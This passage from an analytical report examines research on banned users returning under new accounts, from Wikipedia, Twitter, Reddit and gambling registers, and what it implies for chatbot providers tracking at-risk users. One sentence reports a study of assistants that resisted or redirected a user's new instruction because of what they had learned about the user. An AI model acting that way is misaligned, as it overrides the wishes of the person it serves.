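The researchers then used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that combines several measurements into one score, to test whether software could help moderators at three points: when they ban the parent account, soon after the child account opens, and when someone reports the child account for abuse.

At the first of these points, the software predicted whether the owner of a banned account would come back, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.78. This means that if you picked one evader and one non-evader at random, the software would give the evader the higher score about 78 times in 100. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

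That result may be less certain than it looks. Niverthi and colleagues describe a test set of 2,555 accounts with 120 non-evaders for every evader, which would include only about 21 evaders. But they also write that they set aside a fifth of the parent accounts for testing, which would be about 1,700. If the test set had only about 21 evaders, a different sample could easily have given a noticeably higher or lower AUC.

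For early detection, the software had to recognise a child account after three edits, half the number that a typical child account made before moderators caught it. The researchers gave it true pairs of parent and child accounts, and false pairs that matched the same parents with ordinary accounts opened at about the same time as the child. The AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.90 when the software had to distinguish child accounts from other abusive accounts at the time of a ban.

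The share of evaders the software catches depends on the score at which it flags an account, so an AUC of 0.85 does not mean that it catches 85% of them. A lower threshold catches more evaders but also flags more innocent people. If the scores of evaders and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, every row of the table below is consistent with an AUC of 0.85. The last column assumes 57 ordinary accounts for every child account, as in the researchers' test.

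| Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | Child accounts caught | Flagged accounts that really are child accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% | 13% |
| 15% | 67% | 7% |

Even these figures probably overstate how well a live system would perform. The researchers limited the number of ordinary accounts in the test because Wikipedia has so many. Evaders would be rarer in practice, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The software also had an easier task than a moderator would, because each true pair already included the right banned account. A live system would have to compare every new account with many banned ones. If it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, checking one innocent newcomer against 1,000 banned accounts would produce about ten false matches.

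The researchers also tested whether the software could find the parent of a known child account. For each child, it ranked about 50 recently banned accounts by how likely they were to be the parent. The researchers scored each ranking by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true parent comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.97, compared with about 0.09 for random guessing. The true parent was in the top five 99% of the time. Together, these two results imply that it came first in roughly 94% to 96% of cases.

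This result is impressive, but it isn't a catch rate either. A warning system's catch rate is the share of people at risk whom it flags. For ban evasion, it is the share of returning users whom the platform identifies. In the matching test, moderators had already identified every child account, and the true parent was always on the list. The test shows that software can save an investigator a lot of work once they know an account belongs to an evader.

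### The evaders missing from the data

The Wikipedia data contains only evaders whom moderators caught, which is the main problem with using it to estimate either rate. Suppose Wikipedia bans 1,000 people and moderators catch 90 who return. The dataset gains 90 pairs whether 100 people returned, and moderators caught 90% of them, or 900 returned, and moderators caught 10%.

The return rate calculated from the published totals depends on which total is used as the denominator. The researchers began their search for non-evaders with 1,354,956 records of banned accounts, and dividing the 8,551 pairs by that number gives 0.6%. After they removed known sockpuppets and some other kinds of blocked account, 55,027 non-evaders were left. Adding the 8,551 parents to these and using the sum as the denominator gives 13%. Dividing by the 18,707 sockpuppet groups gives 46%, but every group is there because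 someone had more than one account.

None of these percentages is the share of banned users who return. In all of them, a banned user counts as a non-evader if moderators never connected them to a later account. Some of the "non-evaders" in the prediction test may therefore have returned unnoticed, and if the software correctly gave one of them a high score, the test counted it as a mistake.

The 3.5-day median has the same problem. It covers only the child accounts that moderators eventually caught, and the ones they missed may have lasted for years. If moderators never catch half of all child accounts, the median lifespan for the whole group is at least as long as that of the longest-lasting account they caught. The typical return time could also be wrong, because the dataset leaves out people who came back after March 2021 or came back unnoticed.

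OpenAI found Jesse Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge had made her name public. If OpenAI had compiled a dataset like Wikipedia's the day before the attack, it would have listed her as a banned user with no known second account.

The researchers also left out people who returned and behaved well, because they wanted to study cases in which both accounts were abusive. A platform might be happy to leave these well-behaved users alone, but a study of how often banned users return would need to count them.

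### Suspended extremists on Twitter

*Resurgent Insurgents* (Wright, Denney and colleagues, 2016), a study of jihadist accounts on Twitter, comes closer to measuring how many suspended people return. It covers 1,920 English-language accounts collected between May and July 2015. The sample began with 34 accounts that supported jihadist groups and gradually grew to include others that many accounts in the sample followed. Twitter had suspended 1,080 of the accounts by the end.

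Wright and colleagues looked for accounts with nearly identical profiles and counted each set of matches as one person. Among the suspended accounts, 1,066 had enough profile information to compare. These belonged to an estimated 757 people, of whom 114, or about 15%, had more than one suspended account. The researchers report 10.7%, but they appear to have divided by the 1,066 accounts instead of the 757 people. In the whole sample, including accounts that were still active, 12.9% of people had more than one account.

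The true share of suspended Twitter users who returned could be well above or below the 15% that Wright and colleagues estimated. They counted anyone with several accounts, including people who had opened a backup before Twitter suspended them and people who had only changed their username, which would make the estimate too high. But they would have missed people who returned with a different profile, outside the network they were following, or after the study ended.

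The study does show how much a small group of persistent users can distort the figures. The 114 people with several suspended accounts had an average of 3.71 each, or about 423 in total. They made up 15% of suspended people but held 40% of the suspended accounts. A platform that counts accounts could therefore rightly conclude that returning users are a large part of its problem, even if counting people would show that most suspended users don't come back.

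Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, tracked the accounts on a list of mostly English-speaking Islamic State (ISIS) supporters, kept by one supporter. Twitter suspended an average of about 1.8% of the listed accounts per day from 25 August to 21 September 2015. The true rate was higher because some accounts opened and closed between the researchers' daily checks. At a constant 1.8% per day, Twitter would suspend about 40% of a fixed group of accounts in four weeks.

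Despite this, the network stayed roughly the same size. New or returning accounts must have replaced many of the suspended ones, but Berger and Perez did not estimate how many belonged to returning users. They did follow four users in detail, chosen because they had returned most often. All four lost followers and became less active during the study, and they rarely regained their earlier reach even when Twitter went a while without suspending them.

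Wright and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Accounts whose owners had several accounts gained a median of 43.8 followers per day, compared with 8.4 for other accounts. They concluded that suspensions were less disruptive than earlier research had suggested.

Both findings can be true. Someone who had 2,000 followers before a suspension might gain 40 a day afterwards, much faster than a newcomer, and still have only 400 when the next suspension comes ten days later. Twitter could therefore reduce a user's influence without keeping them off the platform. This is useful against propaganda, but only where the user needs an audience.

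*Digital Decay* (2017), from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, reviewed 845,646 tweets from 1,782 English-language accounts that supported the Islamic State, starting in February 2016. It describes an uneven, longer-term decline in activity and suggests that Twitter's policies may have contributed. But activity can fall because people give up, move elsewhere, or return and post less, so the total number of tweets doesn't show how many suspended people opened new accounts.

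More recent research on bans doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) examines Reddit's closure of thousands of hateful forums in June 2020, using nearly all the comments on the site. Reddit banned the forums but not their users, who could keep posting from the same accounts. Their behaviour after the closures therefore can't show how often banned users return.

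### What the platforms report

Niverthi and colleagues cite one figure that looks like a catch rate: Reddit's moderators identify only 10% of evaders. They attribute it to a post Reddit published in 2020, *Improved ban evasion detection and mitigation*, but do not explain how Reddit calculated it.

Reddit could not have counted evaders whom nobody had found, so the total must be either an estimate or the number that Reddit's own systems identified. If it is the number identified, the 10% is the share of those evaders that volunteer moderators caught, and their share of all evaders would be even lower. The 10% is also a poor guide to how many evaders the company itself can catch, because the moderators of individual forums don't have access to the same account information.

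Reddit's later figures count suspensions, and one account could receive several. Hypebeast's *Reddit Says It's Banning More Users Who Post Harmful Content* reports that the company issued 6,195,381 temporary and permanent suspensions in 2022. Permanent suspensions tripled from 2021. Reddit attributed the rise partly to stricter enforcement of its rules on ban evasion and harassment, and partly to the removal of spam accounts. That is plausible, but the rise could also mean that more people were evading bans. Reddit can't show that it caught a larger share of evaders without knowing how many it missed.

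In November 2021, the video-streaming platform Twitch introduced an automated tool to detect ban evaders. Silicon Republic reported that the tool marks accounts as "likely" or "possible" evaders of a ban from a particular channel and alerts the channel's owner and moderators. Twitch warned that it would miss some evaders and flag some innocent users. According to PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on*, this is why the tool doesn't automatically ban everyone it flags, though streamers can choose a setting that bans suspicious accounts. Twitch gave no error rates in its warning, so a streamer could not tell from it whether "likely" meant a 60% or a 95% chance.

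Other companies publish detailed counts of enforcement against accounts, but these don't show how many banned people return. Snap, which runs Snapchat, reported 2,936,686 enforcement actions against 1,777,677 separate accounts in the United States in the second half of 2025. For threats and violence, it reported 57,701 actions against 45,563 accounts. Actions outnumber accounts because Snap acted against some accounts more than once. But if Snap closes someone's account and then acts against their next one, that person counts as two accounts.

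According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, will for the first time examine its approach to disabling accounts. The review would be a good opportunity to ask how many people return after Meta disables their accounts, and how long Meta takes to notice.

*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) introduces a public dataset of Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations and a model for finding linked accounts. The model learns from many past cases how to adapt to a new one. In each new case, it trains on just one accused user, as it would in real use, rather than on several accounts that investigators have already linked.

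The new method improved precision, the share of accounts flagged as sockpuppets that are sockpuppets. This is valuable because editors who are wrongly accused can lose their accounts. But precision doesn't measure how many sockpuppets the model misses. If a model flags ten accounts and all ten are sockpuppets, it has perfect precision, even if it misses another 990.

Platforms could estimate how many returning users they miss by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose moderators find 100 returning users and an automated system finds 400, with 40 people on both lists. The system has found 40% of the moderators' cases. If it finds the same share of all returning users, there are about 1,000 in total, and the moderators and the system together have caught 460 of them.

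This calculation assumes that the two methods work independently. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low, so the platform will overestimate the share it catches. It could check the result by investigating a random sample of new accounts in depth, though it would need a large sample if returning users were rare, and most of the people it investigated would have done nothing wrong.

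## Whether the social platform findings carry over to chatbots

It is tempting to use the research on social platforms to predict how well chatbot providers will recognize people who start again. The argument would go like this:

1. Banned users of social platforms often return.
2. The platforms miss many of them.
3. Starting again is at least as easy on a chatbot.
4. Chatbot providers will therefore miss at least as many.

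The Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit figures show that some banned users return and that platforms fail to detect some of them. They don't provide a reliable percentage to apply to a chatbot.

Even if all three premises were true, chatbots would not necessarily have a lower catch rate. The ease of starting again affects how many people return, while the share the provider recognizes depends on what they reveal and how hard the provider looks. Suppose a social platform recognizes 100 of 200 returning banned users, and a chatbot provider recognizes 240 of 400. The chatbot provider misses more people (160 compared with 100) but has the higher catch rate (60% compared with 50%).

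### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when people can easily change their names online. Someone with a bad record can escape it by taking a new name. Other people can't tell that person from a genuine newcomer, so they become wary of all newcomers.

In one example, a woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. A similar hoax upset a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, who then agreed to provide information showing that they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion deterred some newcomers.

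Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game with many rounds. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, they get nothing. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Some players leave after each round and the same number join. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

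When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. A player who can change names freely can take the extra point from cheating and return as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players exploit them often enough that a cheat would lose as much by starting again as they gained by cheating.

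Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than this one. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average score per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average and about 11% if they stay for five, so distrust of newcomers lowers scores most where people come and go quickly.

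Designers of online systems still use this result. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats distrust of newcomers as an unavoidable drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to create. Engadget's recent article *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit looks for suspicious activity from the moment an account opens and makes suspicious automated accounts verify that a human is behind them.

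A chatbot provider could apply stricter content rules to new accounts or withhold some features at first. OpenAI's stricter rules for logged-out users in 2024 had a similar effect, whatever the reason for them. The provider could also charge an entry fee or require a phone number or proof of identity. But Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich offenders can shut out poor people who would have behaved well. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) suggests a compromise for file-sharing networks, in which newcomers are trusted less only when many members seem to be taking new identities to escape bad records.

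These measures also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Someone in distress who opens their first account may look the same to the provider as a returning offender, and demanding identification could drive them away. Friedman and Resnick argue that support forums for diseases such as AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

They propose a way to keep that anonymity while making it harder for people to discard their record. An intermediary would certify one pseudonym per person for each service, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. The intermediary would know that the person had a pseudonym, but not which one. A chatbot provider that accepted only certified pseudonyms could permanently ban someone without learning their name. This would prevent many deliberate resets, but the provider would have to end logged-out use and turn away anyone who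 couldn't prove their identity to the intermediary.

### The choice to start again

A person who wants to shed a record has reason to open a new account when:

**benefit of losing the record > sign-up effort + value of what they leave behind**

*Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) applies a similar rule to newcomers in a file-sharing network. The network gives them the best starting reputation that doesn't make it worthwhile for existing members to leave and rejoin.

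Starting over probably takes no more effort on a chatbot than on a social platform. Opening an account is quick on both, and ChatGPT doesn't always require one.

What people lose by abandoning an account is harder to compare between social platforms and chatbots. People who leave a social platform account lose followers and a reputation, which they can rebuild only if other people cooperate. *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that even people who use pseudonyms have a reason to protect their reputation on a platform where others will recognize the name. Chatbot users lose their saved chats and the chatbot's memory of them. They can retell the basic facts in a few minutes, or sometimes import them into another company's chatbot, but they can't easily recreate months of conversation.

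A chatbot's memory can discourage someone from starting again with a new account after a warning, but it does little to stop them after a ban. Suppose someone values being rid of a warning at $10 and the chatbot's memory at $15, and considers signing up again to be worth $2 of effort. While their account is open, they would give up $17 in value to gain $10, so they stay. If the provider bans them and they lose access to the memory anyway, the only deterrent left is the $2 of effort. A short suspension is different because the person can get everything back by waiting.

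Past use may even be a sign that a banned person will return. On Wikipedia, Niverthi and colleagues found that known ban evaders had typically been active for much longer before their ban than other banned users. Part of the gap could be because moderators can more easily connect accounts with more edits. But it also makes sense that the people who used a service most would most want to return, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

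Privacy concerns can also make people want to start over with a new account. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 Americans who used AI assistants and asked them to choose between hypothetical plans. They placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. Some people might open a new account after learning that staff had read their chats, even though doing so wouldn't necessarily prevent human review.

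### How much people value a chatbot's memory

OpenAI advertises memory with the line "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes", quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). If that is true, staying with one account becomes more valuable over time. Zou also argues that saved preferences, files and conversations make switching harder.

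Participants in *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, whether or not it already remembered measurements from a wearable device. One participant whose chatbot did not remember these measurements wished it would look for patterns of stress in past conversations, which is close to asking for risk detection over time.

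The measured effects of chatbot memory are weaker than advertised. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group and no personal information for another. The summaries did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or make them less likely to drop out. But the researchers paid participants $20 an hour and a bonus for finishing, so they had good reason to stay even without the summaries. Five days is also little time to build up a history that people would miss.

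*MemUse* (2026) found no improvement in satisfaction when a chatbot had memory beyond summaries, and only 11 of 29 users leaned towards the versions with more memory. This doesn't show that people would give up the summaries as well.

For some people, a chatbot's memory is a drawback. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) found that some users of support chatbots wanted a full record of their conversations, while others wanted to remove some of them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that resisted or redirected a user's new instruction because of what they had learned about the user. Someone tired of being treated according to outdated information might prefer a fresh start.

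A memory failure can also suddenly weaken a user's attachment to a chatbot. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), one participant stopped trying to build a relationship with a conversational agent after it forgot their cat's name, and used it only for speaking practice.

If people do value memory, it helps providers detect risk over time by keeping more of each person's conversations on one account. It may also lead people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures with memory and 3.04 without, and the number rose faster with memory over the five days. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. But *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that people may censor themselves when they know an AI will remember what they say. A provider could then keep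 someone on one account but see less of what troubles them.

### Differences that affect the catch rate

Social platforms get a lot of help from their users with moderation. Volunteer moderators made 49.5% of the 167.2 million content removals on Reddit in the first half of 2023, according to *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024). Other users can also report a banned person they recognize on a new account. In a private chatbot conversation, usually nobody else is present to recognize a returning user. That user also has no followers to win back, and so no reason to make the new account recognizable. Both differences make returning users harder to catch on chatbots.

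A chatbot provider has much more private text, which raises the rate at which it can detect returning users. Wikipedia's moderators typically caught a child account after a handful of edits, while a chatbot user may write hundreds of messages. People also tell chatbots about their families, health and past, so a returning user may repeat details that few others share. Jesse Van Rootselaar, for example, mentioned her earlier ban. The provider may also recognize that someone is at risk without learning that they have returned, because text can reveal danger directly.

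But more text doesn't replace every clue Wikipedia offers. Niverthi and colleagues compared pairs of accounts belonging to the same evader with pairs of unrelated banned accounts. Of all the pages either account had edited, the evader's two accounts shared an average of 12%, compared with 0.01% for unrelated accounts. The difference in word overlap was much smaller, at 12% compared with 5%. A chatbot has no public pages for a returning user to go back to, although someone may return to the same unusual subject.

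Niverthi and colleagues suggest that ban evasion may be easier to detect where a service collects personal information, such as bank details, at sign-up. A chatbot provider may therefore find evasion easier to detect on paid accounts than on free ones, and hardest to detect in logged-out sessions.

Outside researchers can't measure any of this themselves. They could study Wikipedia and Twitter because the accounts and posts were public, but chatbot conversations are private and, as Zou notes, the companies' usage data is proprietary. This lack of access does not directly change the catch rate, but it makes a low one easier to miss.

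People in distress differ most from the users in the ban-evasion studies. Most have probably never been banned and have no reason to disguise themselves, so their accounts might be easier to connect if the provider tried. But a system that looks for returning offenders has no banned account to compare with theirs and nothing to trigger a search. Which effect is larger depends on whether the provider looks for connections between ordinary accounts.

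### Deliberate and incidental resets

Some findings from social platforms are likely to hold for deliberate resets. Some banned users will try again, many of them within days. A small group will probably return repeatedly and make up a large share of all banned accounts, as in the Twitter study of jihadist accounts. The provider will find it easier to identify the owner of an account it already suspects than to pick out a returning user among millions of other users. The rates at which banned users return and are caught could still be very different on a chatbot.

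The same research provides little evidence about incidental resets. The Wikipedia data shows how quickly known evaders came back, but not how often a person in despair uses a borrowed computer. The theory of cheap pseudonyms doesn't help much either, because it concerns people who benefit from losing their record. Only the value of memory clearly matters for both deliberate and incidental resets, since someone who wants the chatbot to remember them has a reason to log in.

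To measure incidental resets, OpenAI could start by counting the logged-out users who log in and keep their latest conversation. Each one who already had an account has reconnected a conversation that would otherwise have stayed separate. This count would miss everyone who never logs in. A survey could reach some of them by asking people who have confided in a chatbot how often they were logged in and whether they always used the same account.

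## Moving to another provider

When a person moves to another company's chatbot, the new provider starts without their earlier conversations, safety summaries or warnings, and the old provider knows only that they have stopped writing. Most people who switch probably want a chatbot that is cheaper, better at a task or already on their phone, so the loss of this history is usually incidental.

When someone switches from one chatbot to another, their history is lost once, as it would be if they replaced an old account. If they use several chatbots at the same time, the gap continues, because each company has only some of their conversations. A company can try to link two accounts on its own service, but it can't see what someone writes on another company's service.

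### How many people use several chatbots

Surveys suggest that many Americans use more than one chatbot. The figures below for adults come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), and those for teenagers come from an earlier Pew survey reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

| Chatbot | US adults who ever use it | US teenagers who have used it |
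|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini | 24% | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17% | 14% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 20% |
| Grok | 8% | No figure |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 9% |

The shares of U.S. adults who use ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 68%, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). At least 18% of adults must therefore use both, which is more than a third of all chatbot users. Pew Research Center (2025) also surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% used chatbots. By the same calculation, at least 18% of the teenagers had tried both ChatGPT and Gemini, or 28% of those who used chatbots.

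These figures are minimums because they leave out other combinations of chatbots. But Pew asked whether people ever use each chatbot, so someone who tried Gemini once counts the same as someone who uses it every night. The share who regularly use chatbots from more than one company could be much smaller.

Commercial surveys show more overlap among keen users. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a chatbot company's survey of people comfortable with technology, found that 91% were using or had regularly used ChatGPT and 64% Gemini, so at least 55% had used both. The respondents are not typical of the public.

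How people divide their use among chatbots matters as much as how many they use. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, Tom Grant of the app analytics firm Apptopia describes people choosing particular products for particular tasks. If someone always takes personal problems to the same chatbot, its provider may see the whole pattern. But the article's survey results suggest that many people are less consistent. For learning and self-improvement, 70% used ChatGPT and 60% used Gemini. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 30% used both for this purpose.

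### Companion apps and models on a person's own computer

Companion apps such as Character.ai offer a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or fictional character. In the US, 7% of adults under 30 use Character.ai, compared with 1% of those aged 50 or over. A teenager might do homework with ChatGPT and talk about feeling lonely on Character.ai. OpenAI would then have little chance of noticing that something was wrong. Character.ai might have all the conversations it needed to notice, but whether it did would depend on its safeguards.

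Risk is harder to detect when a person shows emotional signs to one provider and practical signs to another. A man might tell a companion app that he is tired of living and ask ChatGPT how to write a will. The app's company could respond to his despair but wouldn't know about the will, and OpenAI would see an ordinary legal question.

Some people run a language model on their own computer for privacy, to save money or to work offline. No provider receives the conversation, so no company can write a safety summary, have staff review the chat or notify a parent. The model may still detect signs of danger in the current conversation and suggest a helpline, if it was trained to do so. The software may also save past chats on the computer, where a relative could find them, but nobody monitors them for a pattern of risk. Good local models need a fairly powerful computer, which probably keeps most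 people in distress on ordinary chatbots for now.

### What memory import carries over

Memory import tools let people move saved information about themselves to a new chatbot. In the simplest version, the user asks the old chatbot to write out what it has stored about them, then gives that text to the new one. The text might include that they are vegetarian, have two children and prefer short answers.

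Safety information is unlikely to transfer in the same way. OpenAI keeps safety summaries apart from ordinary memory, so a copy of the memory would not normally include them. Staff notes, warnings and bans are records about the user and are also separate from the chatbot's memory. A disclosure could still transfer if the old chatbot had saved it as an ordinary fact, such as "has been depressed since March". The user can delete that line before importing the rest, and may well do so if they want the new chatbot for work.

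A full copy of the old chats would contain more warning signs, because those signs are in the conversations. But the new provider would have to check the chats for signs of danger, which people who import their history to get better recipes may not expect. A safer design would ask them separately whether they wanted to bring anything that might help the chatbot support them in a crisis. This could help people who switch for convenience, but someone trying to escape a ban would say no.

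### Where people go after a ban

Research on social platforms gives some idea of what happens when a ban pushes people elsewhere. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali, Saeed and colleagues studied people who had been suspended from Twitter or Reddit and had accounts on Gab, a social network with looser moderation. They started with 322,397 Gab users and searched Twitter and Reddit for suspended accounts with the same profile names. Because strangers can choose the same name, they used a classifier with 94.5% accuracy to judge which pairs belonged to one person. This left 3,074 Twitter accounts and 5,216 Reddit accounts.

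Most of these people seem to have joined Gab after losing their old account. About 59% of the Twitter users whom the researchers could assess, and 76% of the Reddit users, opened their Gab account after they were last active on the old platform. The others were already using both.

Ali and colleagues report that people posted more often after moving to Gab. Their average number of followers fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab. The former Reddit users also became more toxic, according to software that scores how rude or hostile a post is. Among the former Twitter users, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic.

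The rise in activity is somewhat doubtful, at least for Twitter. The users had posted an average of 51,443 times there, or about 14 times a day even over ten years, compared with 485 times in total on Gab. A few prolific accounts may have inflated the Twitter average. But the researchers also had to rely on archived tweets, and any gaps in the archive would make users look less active before their suspension than they were.

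The study can't show what share of banned users moved, because it began with people who were already on Gab. It also leaves out anyone who changed their profile name, so it probably overrepresents people who wanted their old followers to find them.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two whole communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side because activity was unusual then.

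Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the Incels one. Average posts per person rose, but mainly because the most active members were the ones who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked this by following people who kept the same username. Using an average that limits the influence of extreme cases, they found that these people posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the Incels one. Toxic posts about the community's favourite targets became more common in the Trump community but did not change significantly in the Incels one.

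The totals also give a rough range for how many people moved. In the 120 days before Reddit's restrictions, 80,002 users posted on r/The_Donald. Its replacement had 38,510, of whom 8,651 had the same username as someone on the old forum. If those matches are right, between 11% and 48% of the old forum's active users moved and posted again within four months. The same calculation for r/Incels gives between 2% and 13%. The share may be higher in other cases. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research finding that about half of the QAnon conspiracy theorists on Voat, a Reddit-like site, moved to another site when Voat closed.

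Later studies also differ on how much activity survives a ban. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) bases the finding in its title on 165 bans of 101 influencers. But when the social network Parler went offline in early 2021, overall activity on similar fringe sites rose, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), people from a conspiracy forum were more likely than others to leave Reddit altogether when they moved, and they rebuilt some of their old social ties on the new site.

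Bans on social platforms often reduce harm even when some users move elsewhere. A chatbot user, by contrast, has no audience to lose and can have the same private conversation with another provider the next day, if that provider's model allows it. However, Gab attracted suspended users partly because it moderated so little, while a person who leaves one chatbot may choose another with equally good safeguards. The new provider would not have their safety history, but they would still get a careful reply.

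### What companies tell each other

In signal sharing, one company tells another about a dangerous user or account. The largest established programme is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, officially launched in August 2023 to combat the sexual exploitation of children. When a member finds an offender, it acts on its own platform and can then share an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour as a signal, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. Other members decide for themselves what to do with the signal.

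Lantern's first members included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox, Snap and Twitch (Candid.Technology's *Big tech coalition launches Lantern program to combat CSAM*). Google and Meta also run chatbots, but their membership doesn't show that they use Lantern to protect those chatbots. Five more companies joined in 2025, three of them financial institutions (Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review*).

The Tech Coalition reports that members shared 2,047,982 signals between 2023 and 2025 and took 353,806 actions in response, including 164,575 against accounts. Companies can therefore share information about accounts on a large scale, but these figures don't measure how accurate the signals are, because one signal can lead to several actions and members can ignore a correct signal.

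Thrive covers suicide and self-harm, so it seems closer to what a chatbot provider would need. The Mental Health Coalition, a group of mental health organisations, set it up with Meta in 2024 and named Meta, Snap and TikTok among the first members. According to Meta's *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* (2024), members share hashes of graphic images and videos, and of content that encourages viral suicide or self-harm challenges. A hash lets another company recognise a copy of the same file, but it doesn't help with a private message that a person has just typed, because there is no earlier copy to match.

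Thrive's signals also contain no identifiable information about accounts or individuals, Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said in a statement quoted by the news agency Bernama. Meta supplies the same underlying technology to Thrive and Lantern, so Thrive leaves out people's identities by policy, not because sharing them would be technically difficult.

Companies also share information outside these programmes. WhatsApp told OpenAI about a group running scams from Poipet in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI found that the group was using ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police investigations. It banned the accounts, made it harder for the group to open new ones, and passed its findings to the authorities. The tip also led OpenAI to signs that other people might be in danger, since some of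 the conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

| | What companies share | Who takes part | Does it identify a person at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Accounts, web addresses and other signs of child sexual exploitation | Technology companies and financial institutions | It is designed to identify offenders |
| Thrive | Hashes of suicide and self-harm content | Meta, Snap and TikTok at launch | No, only content |
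| WhatsApp's tip | The existence of a scam campaign | WhatsApp and OpenAI | No, though OpenAI later found signs of possible victims |

None of these would tell a new chatbot provider that a user had been suicidal on another service. Lantern and Thrive also don't cover the kind of ban that OpenAI imposed on Jesse Van Rootselaar for violent content. If she had moved to another company's chatbot, neither programme would have warned that company.

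### Lessons from gambling registers

Gambling companies have tried to solve a similar problem. A person who wants to stop gambling can ask an operator to exclude them, but may then gamble with a competitor. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* describes this as a well-known weakness of single-company schemes. Several countries now have a national register, where a person signs up once and every licensed operator it covers must turn them away.

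Sweden's gambling self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, has strong identity checks. People sign up with an official electronic ID, and licensed gambling sites check the register each time someone gambles. Even so, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) found in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* that 38% of the self-excluded people they surveyed had gambled anyway.

That figure comes from only 65 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 50% through chance. The survey also included only people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Anyone who joined the register early and stopped gambling completely would have been left out, so 38% is probably too high for the register as a whole. A later Swedish study, *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden*, reports that 61% of self-excluded participants had gambled by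 the time of a follow-up survey.

The British figure is much lower, at about 8% of users of Gamstop, the UK's online register, who had gambled with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). The polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 4,600 users for Gamstop, a far larger sample than Sweden's. But some people may not want to admit to using illegal sites, and some may not know that a site is unlicensed. The British survey also asked only about unlicensed operators, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

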